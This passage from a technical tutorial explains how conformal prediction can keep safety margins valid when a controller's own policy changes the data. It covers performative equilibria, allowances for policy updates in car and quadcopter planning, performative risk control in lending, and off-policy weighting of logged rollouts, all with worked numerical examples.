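In the made-up pedestrian rule, a threshold of 1.2 metres produces rollouts whose 90th percentile is 1.2 metres, so recalibrating changes nothing. Machine learning researchers study the same kind of balance in *performative prediction*, where a deployed predictor changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, a bank uses its predictions of default to decide who gets a loan, and the loan affects whether the customer defaults on other debts.

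D(f) denotes the distribution of data that arises when predictor f is in use. A predictor f* is at *performative equilibrium* if it has the smallest average error on D(f*), the distribution that its own use produces. Retraining on data from D(f*) returns f*, so neither the predictor nor the distribution changes.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when conformal prediction can guarantee coverage on D(f*). The answer depends on how strongly the data react. They call the system L-sensitive if, for any two predictors f and g,

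TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × distance(f, g).

In the lending example, the bank sets a cutoff between 0 and 1 for the credit score. A loan changes a customer's probability of default by λ, and the density of credit scores is at most B. Moving the cutoff affects only customers whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs, so L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, L is 0.4, and moving the cutoff by 0.05 changes the distribution of the data by at most 0.02.

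Suppose retraining has brought the predictor within distance ε of equilibrium, and the team then freezes it and calibrates on fresh data. The total variation bound implies that coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a nominal 90% guarantee becomes 88%.

### No general guarantee at L ≥ 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited number of observations can guarantee useful prediction sets at equilibrium in every L-sensitive environment. A set is useful if it leaves out at least one possible outcome. The proof compares two environments that look almost the same during training but have opposite equilibria.

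The outcome is 0 or 1, and the predictor is a single number θ, the predicted probability of a 1. Retraining sets θ to the observed frequency of 1s. Let ε be one in a million.

- In the rising environment, the true frequency is θ + ε, capped at 1 − ε. Each round of retraining raises θ slightly until it reaches 1 − ε, where almost every outcome is 1. The only useful set with 90% coverage is {1}.
- In the falling environment, the true frequency is θ − ε, but never below ε. Retraining lowers θ until it reaches ε, and the only useful set with 90% coverage is {0}.

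Both environments have L = 1, because changing θ by some amount changes the frequency by at most that amount.

For any θ the team tries, the two frequencies differ by at most two in a million. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that n observations carry at most about 4nε of statistical information for telling the environments apart, which is 0.004 for n = 1,000. With so little information, any procedure that always names a single outcome must be wrong at least 47% of the time in one of the environments, while the permitted rate is 10%. More data does not help, because for any n there is a pair of environments with an even smaller ε.

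This is a worst-case result over all environments with a given L. A useful guarantee may still be possible for a particular system with L = 2, because the engineer may be able to measure or model its reactions.

The result also applies only at equilibrium. Starting from θ = 0.5, reaching equilibrium in the hard environments takes about half a million rounds of retraining, and few operators would wait that long. A team that freezes the predictor and calibrates on fresh data gets the ordinary guarantee for that predictor at any value of L.

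Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem does not apply directly to controllers. It allows the data to depend on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold, so calibrating at the end does not change the data. In the car and the robot, the threshold is part of the policy, so setting it changes the data again. The closest equivalent of their equilibrium is a margin that equals the 90th percentile of the scores it produces, and no such margin exists for the robot at the wall.

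The boundary at 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. In the proof, θ and the frequency of 1s are both probabilities, so comparing their changes makes sense. If the quantity that changes is a radius in metres, L is a rate per metre, and switching to centimetres divides it by 100. An engineer therefore can't just compute L for a car and check whether it is below 1.

### The cost in data below L = 1

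For L below 1, a guarantee at equilibrium is possible, but it takes more data as L grows, because feedback magnifies small errors.

Take L = 0.9 and two environments in which the frequency of 1s is 0.05 + 0.9θ and 0.06 + 0.9θ. For any given θ they differ by one percentage point. Setting the frequency equal to θ gives the equilibria, 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, which are ten points apart. In general, a difference of δ grows to

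δ + Lδ + L²δ + … = δ/(1 − L),

because each round of retraining passes on a share L of the previous change.

To keep the equilibrium error below a fixed size, the team has to detect differences 1 − L times as large as it would without feedback. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many observations, so the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². The sample must be 4 times as large at L = 0.5, about 11 times at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

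These factors leave out constants and logarithmic terms. A retraining method by Mahrous and Di Pietro achieves this growth rate, but only for well-behaved loss functions. Their method for more general cases can need a factor of 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 at L = 0.9.

In a simulation with normally distributed data, the number of observations needed to keep the coverage loss below 2 points roughly followed the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97. By this formula, going from L = 0 to L = 0.5 raises the requirement from 204 observations to 525, a factor of 2.6 instead of 4, because 97 of the observations are needed regardless of feedback. The simulation stopped at L = 0.7, so the factor of 100 is a theoretical prediction.

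Another test of the approach used real credit data with simulated applicants who adjusted their details to get a better prediction. With a threshold set on the original data, coverage fell well below the 90% target as the adjustments grew. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were wider.

### Checking whether the threshold affects its own data

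An engineer can check whether this problem applies by asking whether the calibration runs would have looked different had the threshold been in force. If the threshold only appears in a report, they would not. If it triggers a warning to a safety driver, they might. If a planner uses it, they would differ whenever the tube blocks the planned path.

Logs can often give a number. The engineer takes logs that played no part in calibration, feeds their observations to the new policy and counts the runs in which it would have chosen a different action at any moment. In all other runs, the new policy would have produced exactly the same rollout. If the policies differ in a share d of runs, the total variation distance between the old and new rollouts is at most d, and coverage is at least 1 − α − d. For a car that rarely comes near a pedestrian, d might be 3%, which leaves at least 87% of a nominal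 90%. For the robot at the wall, d is 100%. (If the policy makes random choices, the replay has to use the same random numbers.)

When d is large, trial runs that use the threshold are more informative. If coverage is really 90%, the chance of six or more misses in 20 trial runs is about 1%. With the 66.8% coverage from the maze, it is about 70%. Twenty runs can therefore detect a large loss of coverage, but not a loss of a few points.

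The trial runs have to use the real system, with some independent way to stop it. In a simulator built from the robot's own model, the model error would be zero and every run would look safe.

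## Keeping a guarantee valid through policy updates

Recalibrating after every policy change is not enough, because each new threshold is calibrated to the policy that the engineer is about to replace. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by adding an allowance for the next policy change to each threshold. They published the method for planners like the car's in November 2025 and extended it to feedback controllers in June 2026.

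The method works in episodes. At the start of an episode, the engineer has a margin r, which is the radius of the tube that the planner avoids, and a plan π computed with that margin. In the 2025 version, a plan is a fixed list of T commands, and the predictor never changes. Each episode has four steps:

1. *Deploy.* Run π from n independent starts and record the scores.
2. *Recalibrate.* Compute the threshold q from these scores, using the calibration-conditional correction. With 1,000 rollouts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, q is the 939th smallest score.
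3. *Add the allowance.* Choose a new margin that is at least q plus the most by which the coming change of plan can raise any score.
4. *Update.* Compute a new plan with the new margin, and start again.

### Why the allowance works

The method needs a number β_T that limits how strongly scores react to the plan. For any start and any pedestrian, replacing π with π_next may change the score by at most

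M = β_T‖π_next − π‖,

where ‖π_next − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' commands at any time step. If β_T is 2 seconds and no velocity command changes by more than 0.1 metres per second, no score changes by more than 0.2 metres.

The proof pairs each new rollout with an old one.

1. Imagine replaying a rollout under the new plan, with the same start, the same noise and a pedestrian who has the same intentions. Its score rises by at most M.
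2. If the old score was at most q, the replayed score is therefore at most q + M. With 95% confidence over the calibration draw, the old score is at most q with probability at least 90%.
3. The replayed rollout has the same distribution as a real rollout under the new plan. The real one therefore also scores at most q + M with probability at least 90%.

This is a form of *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for data that an adversary may have altered by a limited amount. Here the change of plan, rather than an adversary, alters the data.

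The proof compares old rollouts only with each other, so only they have to be exchangeable. Strictly, they have to be i.i.d., because the guarantee is calibration-conditional. The 2025 paper assumes only exchangeability, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require i.i.d. scores in the 2026 version. Step 3 also requires that nothing except the plan changes between episodes. If pedestrians learn over several weeks that this car always yields, the allowance does not cover the resulting shift.

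The total variation bound handles a policy change by lowering the guaranteed coverage, whereas the allowance keeps the coverage and widens the tube. The allowance helps when a new plan changes every rollout slightly. The total variation distance can then be 1, which leaves no guarantee, even though an allowance of a few centimetres would be enough to keep the coverage.

The 95% confidence applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the chance that at least one margin falls short can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 95% confidence in all 20 margins together, the engineer can set δ to 0.0025, which means using the 955th smallest of the 1,000 scores.

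### Solving for the next margin

The requirement on the new margin is

r_next ≥ q + β_T‖π_next − π‖.

This is circular, because the planner needs r_next to compute π_next. The engineer can try different margins, compute the plan each would produce, and choose the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality. This search can take a lot of computation but needs no new rollouts.

A faster method uses a second constant, L_U, which limits how much the plan changes when the margin does:

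‖π_next − π‖ ≤ L_U |r_next − r|.

With κ = β_T L_U, the requirement becomes r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, so the margin shrinks;
- r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r, so the margin grows.

Both follow from replacing "≥" with "=" and removing the absolute value. In a study with quadcopters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues started from r = 8 metres with κ = 0.6, and the first calibration gave q of about 1.31 metres. The next margin was therefore

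(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

The allowance accounts for 2.51 metres of this, which is 0.6 times the reduction of 4.18 metres. If q had stayed at 1.31, the following margins would have been 2.25, 1.66 and 1.44 metres. The allowance shrinks to zero as the margin settles, because it depends only on the size of the next change.

In the made-up example of pedestrians who get bolder when they have more room, the 90th percentile of the scores is 0.6 + 0.5r. With κ = 0.5 and exact percentiles, the growth formula moves r from 0 to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 metres in one step. This is the balance point, which plain recalibration only approached from below.

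If pedestrians get calmer when they have more room, the danger comes from reducing the margin. Suppose the 90th percentile is 1.8 − 0.5r. At r = 3 it is 0.3 metres, so plain recalibration sets the margin to that value. The car then passes much closer, and the 90th percentile rises to 1.65 metres. With the allowance, the next margin is (0.3 + 1.5)/1.5 = 1.2 metres, which is again the balance point.

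If κ is 1 or more and q exceeds r, no margin satisfies the inequality, because each extra metre of margin requires at least another metre of allowance. This is correct for the robot at the wall, whose error grew twice as fast as its margin. The margin can still shrink at any κ, but it shrinks slowly when κ is large.

### The car and pedestrian experiment

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pedestrian who walks at a steady 0.5 metres per second and backs away from the car (reading the simulation's units as metres and seconds). The retreat speed is 0.5 metres per second when the car is one metre away and 0.1 when it is three metres away. The predictor accounts for the walking speed but not the retreat. A rollout lasts 50 steps, or five seconds, and the car has to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. Each episode used 1,000 rollouts, and the target was 90%.

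With the allowance, the margin shrank from its maximum and settled near 0.78 metres. Tube coverage, the share of rollouts in which the pedestrian stayed inside the tube, remained on target, as did the share of rollouts that kept the required distance. The search and the formula led to the same final margin.

The other rules lost tube coverage:

- *Recalibration without the allowance* had coverage near zero in the early episodes. It recovered once the margin stopped changing.
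- *Reusing the first episode's threshold* led to a margin of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero.
- *Calibrating on pedestrians who did not react to the car* had the same result.

The early failure fits the example of the calmer pedestrians. A wide margin keeps the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacts and the scores are small. The engineer then reduces the margin too far, the car comes close, and the pedestrian backs out of the tube. The simulated noise is also small, so scores under any one plan lie close together, which is why a margin only 0.24 metres too small can fail to cover nearly every rollout.

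### Tube coverage and collisions

Losing tube coverage did not lead to collisions in the other experiments. The clearest numbers come from the maze with 17 obstacles, where the score is the largest model error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 calibration rollouts per episode and 500 for evaluation, and measured the following after 20 episodes.

| Rule | Final margin | Score within margin | Rollouts without collision |
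|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Some margin was clearly necessary, but the three rules that used one are indistinguishable by their collision record. Their coverage differs widely, although their margins differ by only 6%. Much of the coverage above the 90% target comes from the correction for an unlucky calibration set. With 200 rollouts, this correction selects the 198th smallest score, which gives 98.5% coverage on average even without an allowance.

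In the quadcopter study, one drone flew to a goal among five others. The five followed policies trained with a penalty for collisions. The controlled drone's policy ignored them, and a safety filter corrected its commands to keep it out of their tubes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 rollouts per episode for calibration and another 100 for testing.

With the allowance, the margin fell from 8 metres to 1.02 after five updates, and tube coverage stayed above 90%. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Under the rules that kept the first threshold, the margin stayed at 1.31 metres and the reward was lower.

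No rule caused a collision, and tube coverage did not fall sharply when recalibration omitted the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five drones had trained among others that also avoided collisions, so a change in the controlled drone's policy barely affected them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but it hardly tests the protection against policy-induced shift. 100 rollouts without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

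The quadcopter study also overstates its guarantee. It computed a separate threshold for each of the five drones and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all of them together. This guarantees 90% for each drone, but by the union bound only 50% for all five. Scoring each rollout by its largest error over all five drones would give a joint 90% guarantee from the same data.

### The first margin

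Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the first margin is already valid, and suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car might follow. In the pedestrian simulation this is easy, because the pedestrian never backs away faster than 1 metre per second and so ends up at most 5 metres from the prediction, plus a little noise. Real pedestrians can run, and a car that allows for this may find no plan, in which case the method's guarantees don't apply.

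The assumption is needed only to make the first episode safe. The proof for later episodes starts from the measured threshold q, which is valid even if the first margin was not. The 2026 version therefore drops the assumption and allows an unsafe first controller. Collecting the first rollouts still means running that controller, which may require a test track, stand-in pedestrians or a safety driver.

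### Constants that are hard to know

The quality of the guarantee depends on β_T, which the planning paper derives from limits on how fast the car and the pedestrian react. The paper's formula can give a large β_T when applied to the pedestrian simulation.

1. Changing every velocity command by 1 metre per second moves the car by up to 5 metres over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds.
2. If the car stays at least 0.8 metres away, moving it by a metre changes the pedestrian's velocity by at most 0.76 metres per second, or 0.076 metres per step.
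3. A difference in the pedestrian's position also affects the next reaction, so it can grow by 7.6% per step. Over 50 steps this compounds to a factor of about 39.
4. Together, these give a β_T of 5 × (39 − 1), or about 190 seconds.

Changing the commands by 0.1 metres per second would then require an allowance of 19 metres, although the pedestrian can back away by at most 5 metres. With 100 steps instead of 50, β_T rises to about 15,000. The formula is so conservative because it assumes the strongest possible reaction at every step, as if the car stayed right next to the pedestrian for the whole rollout. In the 2026 version, β_T also grows exponentially with the horizon.

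The resulting κ is far above 1. If the planned path touches the tube, an extra metre of margin must move the path by at least a metre somewhere. Moving it that far within five seconds requires changing some command by at least 0.2 metres per second, so κ is at least 0.2 × 190 = 38. At that value, each episode would close less than 3% of the gap between r and q. In the experiment, the margin was close to its final value after three updates, so the actual constants must have been much smaller than those the formula gives.

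Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recommend estimating the constants from data. The engineer tries a range of margins, measures how much the plan and the other agents' paths change between margins, and uses the largest rate of change. Under suitable conditions, this estimate is a valid upper limit on the constants with confidence 1 − δ_β, and the confidence in the final guarantee drops from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β.

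This works in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian under different plans. Such replays are impossible on a real road, and testing a range of margins there means testing some that may be unsafe. Replays are not strictly necessary, because the proof also works if every percentile of the scores moves by at most M. But measuring the percentiles still requires rollouts at margins the engineer has not yet certified.

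There may also be no finite constant to estimate. A pedestrian at the kerb decides whether to go or wait, and a slight change in the car's speed can change that decision and shift the score by several metres. If at most a share d of pedestrians switch, and the allowance covers the rest, coverage is still at least 1 − α − d. The plan can also change abruptly, for instance from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_U for convex planning problems, but keeping a minimum distance from a point is not a convex constraint. The search method doesn't need L_U because it compares the actual plans.

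### Convergence above κ = 1/3

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges when κ is below 1/3. κ was 0.6 in the quadcopter study and 0.8 in a study of an inverted pendulum, but the margin still settled in both.

Let r* be the balance point, the margin that equals the 90th percentile of the scores it produces. The proof shows that one episode multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only for κ < 1/3. This limit comes from the formula for growing the margin. When the margin shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. At κ = 0.6, the factor is 3 for growth and 0.75 for shrinkage.

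With exact percentiles, the rule almost always shrinks. If r is above r*, the percentile q differs from r* by at most κ(r − r*), so q is below r. The next margin is then

r_next = r* + [(q − r*) + κ(r − r*)]/(1 + κ),

where the bracket cannot be negative. The margin therefore never drops below r*, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a quarter per episode at κ = 0.6. If the margin starts below r*, a single growth step takes it to r* or above. So without sampling error it converges for every κ below 1, and the limit of 1/3 is a product of the proof. Sampling error keeps the margin moving around slightly.

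The guarantee holds in every episode, so safety does not depend on convergence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method for robots in crowds, which also recalibrates in rounds but guarantees safety only after it has converged.

### Performative risk control

The allowance requires a limit on how much *any* score can change, whereas *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires only a limit on how much the average loss can change. It covers decisions governed by a single threshold λ, where a higher λ is safer and the people affected react to the threshold.

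Their main example is a bank that automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk of serious payment problems is below a cutoff, 1 − λ. Staff review the other applications. The loss is 1 if an automatically approved applicant has serious payment problems and 0 otherwise. The bank wants to keep the average loss at or below α, even though applicants adjust their details once they know the cutoff.

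The algorithm starts at a threshold with zero loss, which here means approving nobody automatically. It then repeats two steps.

1. Collect n cases under the current threshold λ_old.
2. Move to the lowest λ for which

average loss at λ on these cases + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

Here c is a confidence width for sampling error, and the last term guards against the applicants' reaction. The algorithm stops when a move is smaller than a preset size.

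Suppose α = 0.3, c = 0.03 and τ = 1.4, and the measured loss is half the cutoff. Without the guard, the bank would raise the cutoff from 0 to 0.54 at once. With the guard, it first raises the cutoff to 0.27/1.9 = 0.142. If the loss curve stays the same, the second step raises it to 0.247, and later steps approach 0.54.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the bank uses has an average loss of at most α, and the final one has an average loss of at least α − Δα, so it is not needlessly strict. Li and colleagues achieve this by dividing δ among the maximum number of rounds. If the sample is too small for the requested Δα, the algorithm returns the starting threshold, and staff review everyone.

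The method assumes that changing λ by some amount changes the distribution of losses by at most γ times that amount. Li and colleagues measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, which limits the change in the average loss. The strength of the guard, τ, must be at least γ. They acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the application. The method also needs outcomes for applicants above the current cutoff, but a bank never sees whether someone it turned down would have repaid.

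Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public credit data set, with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that got them approved. Half of the applicants had serious payment problems, and the limit on the average loss was 0.3. Each round used 2,000 cases, with δ = 0.1. Because the team had programmed the applicants' reaction, they could check that γ was at most 1.38. For τ above γ, the algorithm kept the loss under the limit, and a larger τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. The final loss also stayed under the limit for some smaller values of τ, including 0.5, so γ was a cautious threshold in this test. The confidence widths relied on a normal approximation, so the guarantee in this test is approximate.

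A second test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which a lender may care about more than the overall average. The reaction can be concentrated in that tenth, so the guard has to be ten times as strong. Since γ was at most 0.205, τ had to be at least 2.05. The test used 10,000 cases per round, and the final losses stayed within the guaranteed range.

The same idea could apply to the car, with the margin as the threshold and a loss of 1 whenever the pedestrian leaves the tube. A few pedestrians who suddenly switch from waiting to crossing would then be less of a problem, because they change the average only slightly. But the margin would narrow slowly. Suppose narrowing it by a metre can change the miss probability by up to 50 percentage points, so that τ = 0.5 per metre. With a 90% target, 1,000 rollouts per round and 95% confidence over up to 100 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality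 gives c = 0.064. Each step can then be at most (0.1 − 0.064)/0.5, or about 7 centimetres. Going from 5.5 metres to 0.8 would take more than 60 rounds, each with 1,000 new rollouts.

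## Reusing rollouts recorded under another policy

Recalibrating with fresh rollouts means running a new policy before anyone knows how safe it is. An engineer who has rollouts from an older policy would often prefer to reuse them. This is possible if the old policy chose actions partly at random, with known probabilities. The calibration then gives more weight to rollouts that the new policy would produce more often than the old one, and less weight to those it would produce less often.

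### Weighting each score

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues developed the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), mainly for cases where the distribution of a predictor's inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The argument also works for a change of policy.

Let P be the distribution of rollouts under the old policy and Q the distribution under the new one. The weight of a rollout z is

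w(z) = Q(z)/P(z),

so a rollout with weight 3 is three times as likely under the new policy. With exchangeable data, each of the n + 1 unlabelled rollouts had the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of being the deployment rollout. Here that probability depends on the weights:

1. If rollout i is the deployment rollout, the probability of the whole collection is Q(zᵢ) times P(zⱼ) for every other rollout j.
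2. Since Q(zᵢ) = w(zᵢ)P(zᵢ), this equals w(zᵢ) times the product P(z₁)P(z₂)…P(zₙ₊₁).
3. The product is the same for every i, so it cancels. Rollout i is the deployment rollout with probability w(zᵢ)/(w(z₁) + … + w(zₙ₊₁)).

Data are *weighted exchangeable* if their joint density is the product of one weight function per data point and a function that does not depend on the order of the data. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which all the weight functions are the same.

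The threshold q is now the smallest calibration score s for which

total weight of the calibration scores up to s ≥ (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the deployment rollout. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary split conformal rule. If even the largest calibration score fails the test, q is infinite.

The weight w_new depends on actions the car has not taken yet, so an engineer who needs the tube before the run can use the largest weight any rollout could have. This substitution can only raise the threshold.

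Suppose the car randomly chooses once per rollout whether to yield or go. The old policy yields with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9. A rollout where the car yields has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one where it goes has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that scores are uniform between 0 and 2 metres when the car yields, and between 0 and 1 metre when it goes. The 90th percentile under the old policy is 1.6 metres, which covers only 82% of rollouts under the new policy.

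With 99 old rollouts, 50 of them yielding, the weights add up to 99.8. Since w_new is at most 1.8, the total is at most 101.6. At most 10% of this, or 10.16, may lie above the threshold. The deployment rollout accounts for 1.8, and the remaining 8.36 is enough for four yielding rollouts. The threshold is therefore the fifth-largest yielding score, typically about 1.8 metres. The ordinary rule would have left nine scores above the threshold.

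All this requires the old policy to sometimes do whatever the new one might do. If the old car never accelerated past a waiting pedestrian, its rollouts contain no information about what happens when a car does, and the ratio would have a zero denominator. The robot at the wall has this problem because its calibration policy always commanded −0.3 and the new controller never does.

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in some state, no rollout recorded under the old policy shows what follows from the new policy's action. An engineer can still replay the logs and lower the guaranteed probability of safety by the share of runs in which the policies disagree. The alternative is to add random variation to the old policy while recording, but then a car running it has to take some of the new policy's actions on the road.

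### The weight of a whole rollout

Computing Q(z)/P(z) seems to require a complete model of the car and the pedestrian. It doesn't, because most of the model cancels. Write xₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the action. The probability of a rollout is a product of

- the probability of the starting state x₁,
- the probability π(aₜ | xₜ) of each action under the policy, and
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

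Only the second kind of factor depends on the policy. If the other two are the same in calibration and deployment, they cancel, and

w(z) = product over all steps of π_new(aₜ | xₜ)/π_old(aₜ | xₜ).

The pedestrian's reactions are part of the third factor, so they cancel too. The engineer therefore doesn't need the constant β_T, which limited how strongly pedestrians' paths could depend on the car's plan. The old recordings already show how pedestrians react to each action. But the reactions must depend only on what the car does during the rollout. The third factor changes and no longer cancels if pedestrians recognize the new car by its reputation or paint and react differently, or if a software update alters how the brakes respond.

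The cancellation also requires the log to include everything that affected the old policy's choice. Suppose a human driver braked whenever a pedestrian looked distracted, and the log records positions but not faces. The rollouts with braking then contain more distracted pedestrians than the new policy would meet when it brakes, and weights based on positions can't correct for this. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2023) explicitly assumes that the log omits no such factor, which statisticians call the assumption of "no unmeasured confounders".

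### The cost of a long rollout

The product grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the car chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The old policy picks the first action with probability 0.5 every time, and the new policy picks it with probability 0.9. Each first action multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each second action by 0.2. The largest weight belongs to a rollout with 20 first actions:

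1.8²⁰ ≈ 127,000.

The new policy produces this rollout 12% of the time, while the old policy produces it about once in a million rollouts. A typical rollout from the old policy has ten actions of each kind and a weight of 0.00004.

The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). It equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single rollout has all the weight. Under the old policy, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

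(0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²)²⁰ = 1.64²⁰ ≈ 20,000,

so the effective sample size is about n/20,000. By this measure, 20,000 old rollouts are worth one new one.

The requirement for a finite threshold is even stricter. For a 90% target, the calibration weights must add up to at least nine times the deployment weight. The weights of n old rollouts add up to about n on average, and the deployment weight can be as high as about 127,000. Keeping the threshold finite for every possible rollout therefore takes about 1.15 million old rollouts, compared with nine fresh ones.

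The loss is much smaller when the policy changes less. In the table, the new policy's probability of taking the first action varies, while the old policy's stays at 0.5.

| New probability | Largest weight | Effective sample size divided by | Old rollouts for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 2.2 | 345 |
| 0.7 | 837 | 19 | 7,530 |
| 0.9 | 127,000 | 20,000 | 1.15 million |

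The effective sample size can also shrink quickly when commands are continuous. If both policies add Gaussian noise to a speed command, and the new policy's average command is one standard deviation higher at each step, the effective sample size after 20 steps is n divided by e²⁰ (about 485 million). If the average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, n is divided by only 2.2.

The largest weight depends on the number of steps at which the policies differ, because all other steps contribute a factor of 1. If a car makes one random decision per rollout and then follows fixed rules, the largest weight is 1.8 however long the rollout lasts. An engineer who plans to reuse data can therefore limit the randomness to a few high-level decisions and log their probabilities.

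An effective sample size computed from the log can be misleadingly high, because the rollouts with the largest weights may be missing from it. In the 20-step example, 68% of new rollouts take the first action at least 18 times, but there is an 82% chance that none of 1,000 old rollouts do. The deployment weight in the threshold formula guards against this. A new rollout that takes the first action 18 times has a weight of about 1,600, so its threshold is infinite unless the old weights add up to at least about 14,000.

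### Ratios that have to be estimated

If a human driver produced the old rollouts, the engineer has to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the log. Suppose the driver picked the first action with probability 0.5, but the estimate is 0.45, and the new policy picks it with probability 0.55. The estimated weights are then 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 instead of 1.1 and 0.9. With these weights, the old rollouts represent a policy that picks the first action 60% of the time instead of the new policy's 55%. After 20 steps, the largest estimated weight is 55 instead of 6.7.

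Using an estimate ŵ in place of w lowers coverage by at most half the average of |w − ŵ| over old rollouts. In this example, the bound is 5 percentage points for a single decision. Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues cite this bound in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) and warn that the error gets worse over many steps and agents. The engineer also cannot compute the bound without knowing w.

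### Off-policy conformal prediction

*Off-policy* prediction means predicting how one policy will do from data recorded under another. Zhang and colleagues predict the reward a new policy will earn from a given starting state. Weighting complete outcomes directly would require the probability of each reward under both policies, which depends on the unknown dynamics. When they tried this with a wrong model of the rewards, their prediction intervals contained the actual reward less often than the 90% target. They therefore select a subset of the old data that looks as if the new policy had produced it.

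Keeping an old case only when its action matches one drawn from the new policy gives the wrong mixture of actions. Suppose the old policy yields 80% of the time and the new one 50%. Both actions are "yield" in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases and "go" in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so 80% of the kept cases are yields instead of 50%.

Zhang and colleagues instead draw the comparison action from a third policy, with probabilities proportional to π_new/π_old. Here that policy yields with probability 0.2. The recorded and comparison actions are both "yield" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases and both "go" in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, which is the even split the new policy would produce. Selecting only the matches can change the mix of starting states, because the chance of a match may depend on the starting state. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this using only the action probabilities.

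If the old policy is known, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size. If the old policy must be estimated, Zhang and colleagues prove this bound only as the amount of data goes to infinity, provided the estimate converges to the true policy. In both cases coverage is an average over starting states, although each state gets its own interval.

One test of the method used data from a short-video app that showed some users a pop-up recommending its search function. The company had assigned the pop-up at random, so the old policy was known. Four versions of the method had coverage of 91.0%, 90.5%, 89.6% and 90.4%, against a target of 90%. These figures come from held-out users in the same experiment, so they support the statistical correction but do not measure how users would respond if the company switched policies.

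With several decisions, an old case is useful only if every action matches. In the example with 20 steps, the chance of a match is 0.5 per step, so the method would select about one rollout in a million. Zhang and colleagues use more of the old cases by weighting every case instead of selecting some, and by repeating the random selection and combining the intervals. In simulations with three to five decisions and 2,000 cases, coverage was generally on target. They describe the method as inefficient for long horizons and leave the problem open.

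Kuipers and colleagues extend the approach to the paths of several agents, which is closer to the case of the car and the pedestrian. Their method, MA-COPP, predicts a tube around every agent's future path when one agent changes its policy partway through a run. The other agents' policies and the dynamics can be unknown. Kuipers and colleagues include the changing agent's actions in the path, so the weight is exactly the product of the action-probability ratios. If the path contained only positions, they would have to consider every action that could have led to each one, which requires a model of the dynamics.

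Each possible future path still has its own weight and so its own threshold, and checking every path is infeasible in up to 72 dimensions. MA-COPP uses one threshold for all of them, based on the largest weight of any path in the tube. It searches for that weight by sampling paths from a learned model of the agents. If the search misses the largest weight, the tube is too narrow, so the guarantee depends on the search even though the individual weights are exact.

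The first test of MA-COPP had three simulated agents cooperating to cover three landmarks, with a 95% coverage target and 12 predicted steps. One agent's new policy moved it down with a fixed probability, regardless of the situation. MA-COPP met the coverage target when this probability was at most 0.2 but fell below it at higher values, while ordinary conformal prediction was already below the target at 0.1. Between 0% and 7% of MA-COPP's tubes were infinitely wide.

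Using the true largest weight would probably have made all the tubes infinite. The old policy chose each action it did not prefer with probability 0.025, so at a bias of 0.2, moving down could be at least eight times as likely under the new policy. Twelve such moves in a row give a weight of at least 8¹², or about 69 billion, and even a few thousand calibration rollouts are too few to offset that. Finite tubes occur because the search misses such rare paths. This reduces coverage only slightly if the missed paths are also rare under the new policy, but that depends on the quality of the learned model.

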